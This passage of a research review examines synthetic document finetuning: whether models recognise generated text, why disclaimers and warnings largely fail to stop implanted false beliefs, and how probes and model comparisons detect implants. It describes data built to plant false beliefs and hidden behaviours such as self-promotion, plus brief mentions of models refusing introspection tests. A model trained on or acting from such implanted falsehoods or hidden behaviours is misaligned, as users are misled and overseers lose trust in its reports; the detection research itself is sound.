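| ChatGPT | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| A DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B | 46.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 65.7% |

The activations clearly contain information that isn't reflected in the answers, but they may not contain anything that means "I wrote this". Zhou and colleagues used labelled examples to find the directions, and a classifier could separate two writers using any good record of a text's style. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also trained classifiers on activations, to tell models' news summaries from human ones. These classifiers worked about equally well at every layer after the first, as one would expect if the relevant features of style were available throughout the network.

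Zhou and colleagues blame the last step, where the model converts its activations into probabilities for the next token. That step needn't lose much information, since a few thousand activation values determine probabilities for more than 100,000 tokens. Information is more likely lost because a yes-or-no question uses only two of those probabilities. Unless earlier training happened to link "yes" with features of the model's own style, the answer will depend on something else, such as the quality of the text.

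St. Amand and colleagues finetuned three models, each on only about 100 correct answers to questions about authorship. The models generally improved in other test formats as well, which suggests that they already had much of what they needed to recognise authorship. The training also made them prefer their own text when asked to judge quality.

Some models avoid claiming authorship even when they have evidence for it. In Bai's test, GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea" and leaned towards answering no. In another case it rejected GPT-5 as a candidate, reasoning that OpenAI hadn't released the model yet. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in tests about their internal states. Versions of the same models trained not to refuse did better, so a poor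 score can partly reflect how a company wants its assistant to behave.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct has less difficulty recognising its own text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. showed it one-sentence news summaries and recorded the probability it assigned to having written each one. The probability was 0.85–0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. It was almost as high for summaries by the base version of Llama, so the model wasn't distinguishing its own summaries from the base version's.

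The persona Llama wrote in mattered more. G. prompted Llama to write summaries as a librarian, a pirate and other characters, then asked it, without a persona prompt, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. Llama seems to recognise its usual assistant voice rather than everything it writes. Across 22 characters, the probability fell as the gap widened between Llama's entropy when reading as the assistant and its entropy when reading as the character (a correlation of −0.81). Entropy can't be the only clue, because Llama also assigns a low probability to having written famous passages that it has memorised and predicts easily.

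The same model's answer also depends heavily on activations outside the text it is judging. When G. pushed the activations towards low or high entropy at every position, the probability that the model claimed a summary as its own ranged from about 0.99 to 0.05, for both human and machine summaries. Pushing them only at the positions before the summary also had a strong effect, but pushing them only at the positions of the summary itself never made Llama claim human text. This may help explain why small changes to the instructions or format can alter the result so much.

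### Remembering an intention

A model can sometimes recognise its own words in a conversation without relying on their style. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked about the reply, the model usually answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the original sentence. This time the model often answered that the word was intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect, so the model's answer must have depended on its activations from before the reply.

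G. and Lindsey found a similar process in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food but started its answer with words about haggis, and it correctly reported that someone else had written the opening. When they replaced what the model had stored about the prompt with what it would have stored if asked to describe haggis, it almost always accepted the opening as its own. The part of this change related to entropy and surprise made no difference to the answer, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The two forms of recognition therefore seem to use different mechanisms.

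Neither experiment suggests that a model would recognise a training document in this way. When a generator writes a document, it may form a plan while reading its prompt, but the plan's activations disappear when the session ends. A model that later trains on the document, even the one that wrote it, sees only the text.

### When the generator is the same model, a relative or a stranger

If a large post-trained model is trained on documents it generated itself, it probably finds them unusually predictable. How readily it would identify them as its own probably depends on the voice they are written in. G. found that Llama, in its default role, mostly said it had written summaries in the voice of a professor, an academic or even a teenager, but not those in the voice of a wizard or a samurai. Textbook chapters and academic papers might therefore seem more familiar to it than a memoir in a strong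 dialect.

The difference in voice may also matter less as a document goes on. G. had Llama answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then read the answers under an ordinary assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, its average surprise was two to three times as high as when it read them under the matching character prompt. By 80 tokens, well before the end of a typical SDF document, the gap was much smaller because the model had adapted to the voice.

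A trained model may have trouble telling a related generator's text from its own, but shared ancestry doesn't reliably predict this. Qwen3-8B's activations were better at separating its own text from that of the DeepSeek model built on the same base than from Llama's. Training on another company's output can also make unrelated models sound alike. If Kimi K3 learned from Claude's text, as Desai and colleagues suspect, it might mistake Claude's documents for its own.

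When the generator is unrelated to the trained model, the trained model has to rely on general marks of machine writing or on earlier exposure to that generator's text. Llama 3.3's pretraining data ends in December 2023, almost a year before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Llama's high ratings probably didn't depend on familiarity with Haiku's style. Naming a writer seems to require more exposure. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of human stories whose authors it had said it knew well, but of fewer than 2% of texts whose authors it had said it didn't know at all.

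Developers can also train on synthetic documents before post-training, as in *Model Spec Midtraining*. The model is still a base model at that stage. Base models had no entropy advantage on their own text in these tests, and they have no assistant's voice to compare a document with. The model may still distinguish the generator's style from organic writing, because pretraining rewards better predictions and identifying the style early in a document helps the model predict the rest.

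## Whether recognising a document as synthetic changes what a model learns from it

A model that recognises the generator's style may or may not apply what it learns from a synthetic document to other texts. Suppose the model predicts 350°F as the oven temperature for a cake, and a synthetic document gives 450°F. Training can reduce the loss equally by making the model predict 450°F in every text about cakes or only in texts written in the generator's style. Only the first change implants a belief. After the second, the model will still give a user 350°F as the oven temperature.

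A capable model that recognises a document as synthetic might keep its contents separate from what it learns about the world, as a person usually does with an article she knows is fabricated. Or it might absorb the contents regardless, because the next-token loss has no term for the reliability of a source. Training on the synthetic documents alone doesn't favour either outcome, since both kinds of model would predict those documents equally well. Organic text can favour the first. If the synthetic documents give 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, a genuine recipe in the same training run raises the loss of a model that predicts 450°F everywhere, but not of one that predicts it only in the generator's style. This pressure is probably slight, though, because few of the web pages that Slocum's group mixes in are likely to be cake recipes.

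### How a model can learn to trust a source

Ordinary finetuning can teach a model to make more use of one source than another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people random strings as aliases, then trained a model on definitions and question-answer pairs. The definitions linked each alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. The question-answer pairs used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

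Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. The answers always fitted the person named in definitions with the first tag, and never the person named in definitions with the second. For example, a definition with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK. A model could therefore predict the answers better by using definitions with the first tag and ignoring those with the second.

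In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags but with no questions. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better for those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The tags had meant nothing before the first stage, so the difference must have come from that stage. They call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn without being explicitly trained to. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had memorised both but made more use of those with the reliable tag. A low loss on synthetic documents is therefore poor evidence that a model believes them.

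When the tags matched the truth only half the time, they made no difference. When they matched it 95% of the time, the model relied more on a false definition with the reliable tag than on a true one with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false definition.

The effect may come from the directions in which training moves the weights. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. A small training step of size η on the definition changes the question's loss by about

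ΔL_q ≈ −η · (g_d · g_q)

Learning the definition also improves the answer if the two gradients point in similar directions, so that their dot product is positive, but doesn't affect the answer if they are at right angles. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle for new aliases before the model had trained on their definitions, and found that the gradients were already better aligned under the reliable tag. The effect also weakened as they averaged each step over more examples, as expected if the randomness of small-batch steps helps to align gradients. But performance on everything else fell too, so this second result is hard to interpret.

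Some features of the experiment limit what it can show about SDF. The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and only in models with at least about a billion parameters. In one test, the model internalised definitions with a tag it had never seen more strongly than those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why. The data were also artificial, with thousands of questions showing how reliable each source was.

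In a related experiment with named sources, Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, in which "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" always disagreed. For 40 chatbots, the data also contained unattributed descriptions that matched one source or the other. Asked about the remaining 20, the model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time if TechNews had always matched the unattributed descriptions, 92% if it had matched them in three cases out of four, and 60% if the two sources were equally reliable. However, the model only had to repeat a description, and early attempts to test whether it would act on the more reliable source's descriptions were inconclusive. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets results like these as inference to a hidden cause, in which a source's reliability would explain why its statements agree with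 other data.

### What pretraining teaches about style

A model could learn similar lessons from pretraining without any tags, because some kinds of text agree with the rest of the corpus more often than others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with one version in each of two styles, then compared the probabilities the model gave to the conflicting facts. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 63.9% of the time and well-spelled text to badly spelled text 59.5% of the time, but had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%).

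The preference for newspapers over novels didn't depend on the style of the test sentences, and was 64.8% even when they sounded like a novel. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed new biographies to invented newspapers and varied how often other training text supported each newspaper. The model came to prefer whichever newspaper had more support.

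These preferences may well favour synthetic documents. Generated text is spelled correctly, and many SDF documents imitate textbooks, news reports and academic papers. Machine-like style would count against a document only if the pretraining corpus contained a lot of machine-written text that other text contradicts. Assistants are mostly accurate about common subjects, so a model may have had little opportunity to learn to associate their style with false claims.

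Models seem able to use signals that merely group documents together. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned more efficiently when each page began with its web address, and that scrambled addresses worked as well as readable ones. The paper suggests that models may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise the data better without judging its quality. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels speed up pretraining. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. A generator's style could act as a label of this kind, but a label can help a model predict text without making it treat that text as less reliable.

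### Documents that admit to being false

To test whether models discount documents they recognise as synthetic, Slocum and colleagues made the documents' origin increasingly obvious. They first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's post about SDF, with references to the claims under test removed, and then on the synthetic documents. The implanted beliefs were as strong as usual. Putting the post in the prompt of models that already had implanted beliefs didn't weaken those beliefs either. However, a model could know about SDF without suspecting that a particular document was produced with it.

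The researchers next added a prefix to every document, stating that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false world and identified which parts were untrue, and a third introduced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All three prefixes lowered belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in less egregious ones. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models noticed the disclaimer and recognised the content as false.

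The difference between claims could arise even if a warning has the same weak effect on all of them. False claims were easier to implant when the original model assigned a higher probability to the false answers, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, so belief rates for plausible claims were already close to the maximum. If a warning always subtracts 1 from the log-odds of belief, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a belief rate of 95% falls only to 87%, while one of 50% falls to 27%. The effect would therefore be visible mainly on claims that were hard to implant.

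An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with synthetic conversations that each opened with a system prompt describing the false world, labelling it false and telling the model to act as if it were true. After this training, the model didn't believe any of the claims when the prompt was absent. The conversation format and the instruction to pretend both mattered. Disclaimers in conversations lowered belief only in egregious claims, just as they had in documents. An instruction to pretend at the top of a document stopped the model from believing the egregious claims and, on one demanding test, substantially lowered its belief in the others, but didn't eliminate it.

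### Why pretending works

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changes the part of the model that plays roles but not its ordinary, truthful character. Research on a technique called inoculation prompting offers a more specific mechanism. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which would normally teach the model both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model replied in English if the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals.

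Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour during training. For a single token, if the model gives the actual next token a probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score (the number from which the model computes the probability) is −(1 − p). If a model gives "450" a probability of 0.02 in an ordinary text about cakes, the push towards "450" is 0.98. If an instruction to pretend raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. An assistant that is good at following instructions will already write about 450°F ovens when told to, which leaves little for training to change.

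This may also explain why conversations and documents differ, since post-training teaches a model to obey a system prompt in a conversation but not text at the top of a document. But surprise can't be the only factor. The longer disclaimer also summarised the false world, which must have made the documents more predictable, yet the model still learned plausible claims.

As this account predicts, Tan and colleagues found that prompts describing the unwanted behaviour suppressed it, while a similar prompt without the description did not. A prompt can also acquire its effect from earlier training. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, to reply in Spanish when its prompt named it Bob and in capitals when the prompt named it Alice. "You are Bob" then suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" was less effective at suppressing capitals, so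 a learned association doesn't always transfer fully.

### Negation neglect

*Negation Neglect* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a model learns a claim from documents that deny it. The study finetuned models on documents about false claims, with and without warnings that the claims were false. It also put the documents with warnings in a model's prompt.

| How the model met the claim | Belief rate |
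|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with corrections | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

Training without warnings raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points, and training with them raised it by 86.1, so about 96% of the effect remained. On the log-odds scale the figure was about 93%, so the 100% limit on belief rates isn't hiding a much larger effect of the warnings. When the documents with warnings were placed in a prompt instead, they raised belief by only 12.8 points, so the model could understand the warnings when answering a question about text in its prompt.

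Models tended to absorb claims even when documents called them false, labelled them as fiction or attributed them to an unreliable source. Putting the negation inside the sentence that made the claim nearly removed the effect. In the cake example, a model would learn roughly what the sentence says from "bakers do not set the oven to 450°F", but if the document said "bakers set the oven to 450°F" and put a warning in the next sentence, the model would learn that bakers do use that temperature.

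Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that corrections work well when they replace the false statement. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires had claimed more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and that 24 had been charged with allegedly lighting fires deliberately. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with three for models trained on corrected versions of the same posts and one for models trained on unrelated text. The corrected posts no longer contained the false sentence, so the models could not learn it from them.

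Correcting a model afterwards is less dependable. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then trained them on the true ones. The models recovered the facts, but decisions that depended on those facts didn't fully recover. The tests also gave different results for how strong the false beliefs had been. Before any correction, eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons. In a game where a fixed rule chose a city from the model's yes-or-no answers, false training raised the rate of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Belief rates from direct questions, with or without warnings, may therefore poorly predict what a model will do.

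These results complicate a proposal in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), which recommends training models on falsehoods with explicit negative labels and paired corrections. If the label is in a separate sentence, the model may learn the falsehood without learning that it is false. Most of the benefit would then come from the correction, and training on the correction alone might work better.

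### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model doesn't reason about the text during training. When a document with a warning is in the prompt, the model can refer to the warning as it writes an answer. In training it writes nothing, so it has no step at which to conclude that it should ignore the document. This fits the gap between 15.3% and 88.6%, but it can't be the full explanation, because implicit meta-learning and a "not" inside a sentence both change what a model learns from text without any reasoning.

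Perhaps a warning affects what a model learns only if earlier training has taught the model what the warning implies. The tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had no effect until the first stage made them informative, and "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish only in a model that had learned what Bob does. Denials within a sentence are common in organic text, but disclaimers above a page of confident, detailed falsehoods are rare, so a model may never have learned what such a disclaimer implies for its beliefs.

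Fiction and unreliable sources are also common in organic text, yet those labels failed too, which is a problem for this explanation. Even familiar negation can have a limited effect. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The "is" statements influenced the model's answers more than the "is not" statements when the questions asked for the person behind an alias, but not when they asked about facts such as where the person had lived. A cleaner test would train a model on many claims that carry warnings, together with organic text that contradicts those claims, then introduce new claims with the same warnings. If lack of experience is the problem, the new warnings should work.

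A third possibility is an inductive bias, a tendency of the learning process to prefer one solution among several that fit the data. "Cakes bake at 450°F" is simpler to represent than "some documents with a warning at the top say that cakes bake at 450°F". It also helps to predict other sentences that depend on the claim, such as those about the colour of the crust or the cost of oven repairs. A model could learn both versions, but gradient descent may find the simpler one sooner.

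The training objective offers only limited protection against a consistent falsehood. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines models trained on contradictory answers to the same questions. It measures the correct answer's share of the total probability of the correct and false answers. When the false answers followed a pattern the model could learn, this share fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it, although the correct answer remained more probable than the one false answer that fit the pattern. SDF documents follow a very simple pattern, giving the same false answer every time.

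A side effect of SDF is further evidence of such a bias. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents that mention invented companies and products and were meant to give it four hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself. They then asked the model whether other things were real or fictional. It gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, 53%, up from 3%. They call this reality drift. The documents had nothing to do with either, so the training seems to have made the model more likely to treat things as real in general. That would lower the loss on many documents about invented companies at once.

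A short tag at the top of each document, with no warning in it, reduced the drift. Average belief in well-known fictional things fell from 51.7% to 25.7%, and in made-up names from 58.8% to 27.7%. The model also showed the intended behaviours less, by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale. It therefore seems to have linked part of what it learned to tagged documents, including some of the behaviour the developers wanted it to show everywhere.

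### Scale, learning rate and low-rank updates

All these experiments involve finetuning, and models may learn differently in pretraining or at larger scale. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that belief stayed level or rose with size. But those documents carried no warnings, so the comparison can't show whether larger models heed warnings better. Implicit meta-learning and the preference for newspapers both grew with model size in their respective tests. A larger model may absorb a claim more quickly and also connect it better with its source, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

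A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, can lead a model to believe a claim outside the context in which it learned it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each followed a tag stating the document's false fact. The aim was for the model to believe whatever fact the tag contained and otherwise behave normally. With the fact in the tag, belief was the same within 64 steps at all three learning rates tested (0.00006, 0.00012 and 0.00024). Without the tag, belief stayed at its original level at the lowest rate but rose at the two higher ones.

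Warned documents might likewise do less harm at a low learning rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the tag in this study contains the fact explicitly and makes the document easier to predict, as an inoculation prompt does. The full training mixture also included ordinary untagged requests, paired with the original model's own responses. Training on these favoured linking the facts to the tag. A warned SDF collection usually contains nothing equivalent.

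The last objection is that much of the evidence on SDF comes from models trained with LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix instead of adjusting every number in it. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a LoRA update of rank 64 has 2 × 8,192 × 64 adjustable numbers, or about 1 million, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself. Such a small update might be able to store "cakes bake at 450°F" but not a rule about when to disregard it. Slocum and colleagues typically use rank 64, and *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that all the SDF work at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, has used rank 32.

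But low rank doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning a conditional rule. The model that kept its false facts tied to the tag at the lowest learning rate also had a rank-64 update. For belief alone, even a rank-1 update gave strong results after ten passes over Slocum's documents, though poor ones after a single pass. Nutter and colleagues found much the same result in their main comparison with higher ranks, higher learning rates and more passes, but they tested these variations on only one of the four behaviours. Training all the weights on warned documents would be a more direct check.

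### Why models know that Harry Potter is fiction

If models ignore labels such as "fiction", it is puzzling that they treat Harry Potter as fictional. Their pretraining data presumably includes long passages that present his spell-casting as fact, yet before SDF, Qwen3-14B gave him only a 1% chance of being real.

The books are a small part of what a model reads about him. Other texts call him a character, name the author, review the films and discuss the actors, and many of these put his fictional status in the same sentence as his name. *Negation Neglect* found that a denial works in that position. The style of the books may also help, if models have learned from other novels to give less weight to what novels assert. Organic text such as news reports and history books also constantly contradicts the story by describing a world without wizards, so a model that took the books literally would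 predict that text badly.

A warned SDF collection has almost none of this. Its documents look like factual writing, the label is separate from the claim, and hardly any other text in the training run depends on the claim being false. A developer could test whether this matters by surrounding an invented story with synthetic reviews, author interviews and fan discussions, then checking whether the model learns that it is fiction. The timing of training may also matter. Nutter and colleagues trained the same kind of update on the base model and then added it to the post-trained one, which avoids changing the post-trained weights during SDF. The resulting model gave Harry Potter a 25% chance of being real, less than half the figure for ordinary SDF but still far above the original 1%.

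## What a trained model can tell about which of its beliefs were implanted

A model can't consult its training documents after training. When a user asks the cake model about oven temperatures, nothing in the conversation shows where the figure of 450°F came from. Any clue must be in the weights or the activations they produce. A researcher usually has access to the original model from before SDF, and sometimes to the documents. SDF may therefore leave a trace that a researcher can read easily but the model can't use.

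### Warning the model

Slocum and colleagues gave their SDF models a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked for answers based on common sense and first principles. Belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly. When they used a persuasive prompt to make the original model accept the same claims, the same warning reduced its belief substantially. A model told to pretend the claims were true also showed high belief on ordinary questions and low belief after a warning. SDF models therefore don't seem to be merely pretending to believe the claims.

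The warning doesn't mention cakes, so the model has to work out which belief is suspect. An easier test was to show each model a text based on its implanted claim and ask what was false in it. Most models missed the false claim unless it was among the least plausible. One model, which had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when criticising a text. Its original knowledge had evidently survived, and the wording of the request determined whether it used that knowledge or the implanted law.

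Qwen3-32B's belief rate stayed about the same when Slocum and colleagues gave it up to about 1,200 tokens to reason and told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was. The model changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. When it did, it typically moved towards the truth on egregiously false claims and towards the falsehood on plausible ones. It seems to have been judging plausibility, which is a poor guide to whether a belief came from SDF.

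### Naming the implanted claim

Naming the false information is harder, but after SDF without web pages or a tag, models could do it for some claims. One model had learned that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval from US regulators. When told that it had recently learned something false and asked what that might be, it listed subjects where errors are common. The first was medical research, with Relyvrio as an example.

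Slocum and colleagues also told models that the recent information was true and asked them to identify it. The models named the implanted claim about as often as they did for the first question. If a model names its claim in 30% of answers to either question (an invented figure), its answers show what the training was about but provide no evidence that the model regards the claim as false.

Salience is a simpler explanation: the model already brings up the subject too often, and a question about recent training gives it another occasion to do so. The same claim came up when a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The model suggested a scene in which a Dr. Rodriguez, whose sister had died of ALS, reviews Relyvrio's results. It also mentioned the drug to someone considering a career in healthcare policy.

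Mixing in web pages made these reports less common, and adding the masked tag almost eliminated them, probably because a user's question doesn't contain the tag that the model has learned to associate with the subject. Belief hardly changed, so a model that can't name its implanted claim may hold it just as firmly as one that can. Cutting the collection from 40,000 documents to 8,000 also reduced salience but weakened belief, as did including the tag's own tokens in the loss.

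Conversation helped models identify the implanted claim. A second model, which didn't know the claim, questioned the trained model over four turns, and together they often identified it correctly. Salience could explain this too, since the second model can ask more about a drug that the trained model keeps mentioning.

A better test of self-knowledge would be to implant several true and false claims in one model and ask it which are true. All of the claims would be salient, so the model couldn't sort them by salience alone. It could still use plausibility, so the true and false claims would have to be equally believable.

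### Asking about surprising beliefs

Slocum and colleagues often elicited the implanted claim by asking about surprising beliefs, without mentioning training. The question probably works by evoking the language of surprise in which the model learned the claim.

The model can answer without knowing that anyone implanted the belief, and without doubting it. True discoveries can be surprising too, so a researcher could ask the original model the same question and discard any beliefs that both models mention. The trained model can't make this comparison because it has no access to the original model's answers.

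### What a truth probe measures

Activations may contain information that a model's answers don't reveal. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. For a statement that produces activations h, a linear probe computes

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The simplest way to choose w is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

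Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general knowledge, using activations from layer 35 of their trained Llama 70B models. They applied it to pairs of statements that gave, for example, 450°F and 350°F as the temperature for baking cakes. An implanted claim passed the test only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Most claims passed, but the most egregious ones failed.

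However, claims that the researchers had only put in a prompt also scored well on the probe, although models gave up many of them under pressure. The probe may therefore respond to whatever the model is treating as true at the moment. If so, a good score can't be used to tell a lasting belief from a temporary assumption, and it is even less useful for identifying where a belief came from.

### A probe trained to find the implants

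Slocum and colleagues also asked whether any direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They call this adversarial probing. It worked as follows:

1. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They also chose 20 subjects that they left out of the training.
2. For each of the 60 subjects, they collected the model's activations at layer 15 on true and false statements.
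3. They trained a linear probe to separate the true statements from the false ones on 59 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one.
4. They repeated this until every subject had been the test subject once.

The 20 true implants prevent the probe from using a shortcut. If one direction in the activations meant "learned from synthetic documents", a probe could use it to label every implant false. That would be correct if all the implants were false, but it would mislabel the true ones. The untouched subjects provide a further check, because the probe also has to work on ordinary knowledge.

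Training order could provide a similar shortcut. SDF comes after pretraining, so signs that the model learned a claim recently could indicate that the claim was implanted. Krasheninnikov and others studied such traces of training order in 2025, and Slocum and colleagues name them as a possible confound. The true implants also control for this, since the model learned them in the same training run.

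The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It failed on all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia's supposed withdrawal of its BRICS application. It identified only two of the five claims about earlier events. With so few claims, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 5% to 85%.

The model had no knowledge that contradicted claims about events after its cutoff, so the probe could detect a false one only if it was generally implausible or if the documents for false claims differed in some way from those for true ones. Any such difference was too weak or inconsistent to help with a subject the probe hadn't seen.

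Slocum and colleagues then removed the true implants so that the probe could use signs of synthetic training as well as signs of falsehood. The probe detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff, although it still mostly missed two of them. It still classified all the claims about events after the cutoff as genuine. SDF therefore seems to leave a detectable mark on some implanted beliefs, but not all.

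These tests cover only linear probes at one layer of one small model, so a more complex classifier might do better. Training each probe also required labels for 59 subjects, and a model has no list of which of its beliefs are false.

### What the probe picked up

To find out what the probe was using, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They examined the 20 features that matched the probe most strongly, either positively or negatively.

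Some of the features were unsurprising. One that responds to false geography, such as the claim that Toronto is Canada's capital, pointed towards "false", as did one for conspiracy theories. Others responded to labels such as "true" and "false", and probably reflect the format of the test.

Two other kinds of feature were less obvious. A "hypothetical" feature, which responds to questions such as what would happen if someone pitched a baseball at 90% of the speed of light, pointed towards "false", so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like imagined scenarios. Features for normality pointed towards "true". One responds to typical data and majority groups, and another to cautious or traditional choices.

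Slocum and colleagues suspect that the normality features arise because the documents often present their claims as surprising. If so, the probe may partly detect how the generator wrote about a claim. This would help separate false implants from true ones only if the documents for false claims used more of this language. Alternatively, false statements may be more unusual in general, whoever wrote about them.

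Neither kind of feature shows that the model disbelieves the claim. A person may store a strange but true fact together with other strange things. To test whether the "hypothetical" feature matters, researchers could suppress it while the model answers and check whether belief in the claim rises.

### Comparing the trained model with the original

It can be much easier to find out what a model learned in finetuning if the original model is also available. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction, and that researchers can identify the subject from that direction.

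Slocum and colleagues used a similar method on Qwen3-1.7B. They ran the original and trained models on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at layer 15. They converted this average into a list of words and counted how many of the top 20 related to the implanted claim. Many did, although the web text was unrelated to the claim. When they pushed the trained model's activations further in the same direction, the model wrote text that resembled its training documents. Adding more web pages to the training data weakened this trace, but the model still believed the claim.

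Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered the claims in more detail without using activations. Their method needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to each next token. It samples tokens according to the score

(1 + β) · log p_trained − β · log p_original

With β at its usual value of 1, each token's weight is the square of its probability under the trained model, divided by its probability under the original model.

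In an invented example, the trained model gives "oven" a probability of 0.04 and "first" a probability of 0.1, while the original model gives them 0.001 and 0.1. The trained model alone would produce "oven" 0.4 times as often as "first". The combined method gives "oven" a weight of 0.0016/0.001 = 1.6 and "first" a weight of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, so it produces "oven" 16 times as often. To avoid nonsense, the method considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the trained model's most likely token.

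Brzozowski and colleagues looked for implanted claims without having to guess their subject. They had the trained model write texts without the chat format, starting from nothing or from a single word such as "The" or "In". Another model read 50 of these texts and described what the trained model had learned, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms from the implanted claim. They tested five claims in four models, and the average score was 4 or more in 16 of the 20 cases. The method of Minder and colleagues averaged 2.42 and usually identified the general subject but few details.

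The original model's probabilities mattered most for the largest model tested. When Brzozowski and colleagues set β to 0, sampling from the trained model alone, the average score was still 3.71 for Gemma 3 1B but only 1.82 for Qwen3-32B. A larger model's unprompted text may therefore reveal little about its finetuning, even when a comparison with the original model, which the trained model can't make by itself, reveals a lot.

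The method also recovered a name characteristic of the generator, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appeared in the output for all five claims, as a baking researcher, the chair of a drug committee, a technology executive, a political researcher and a materials chemist. Depending on the claim and the model, 3 to 40 of the 50 texts named her. For four of the claims, her name was in 24.6% to 56.0% of the training documents. The Dr. Rodriguez in the suggested scene for the novel is probably the same character.

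The cake claim was an exception. Only 0.5% of its documents mentioned Rodriguez, but about 49% of the recovered texts did. How often a name appears in the output is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often it appeared in the training data. But a researcher who found the same invented expert in models trained on unrelated subjects would have good reason to suspect that the same generator produced their training documents.

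### Looking for words of doubt

A model might assert an implanted claim even though its activations still represent the claim as false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tests this with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix J that estimates how a small change in that layer's activations would affect the final layer. They multiply the activations by J, then apply the model's last step to convert the result into scores for words.

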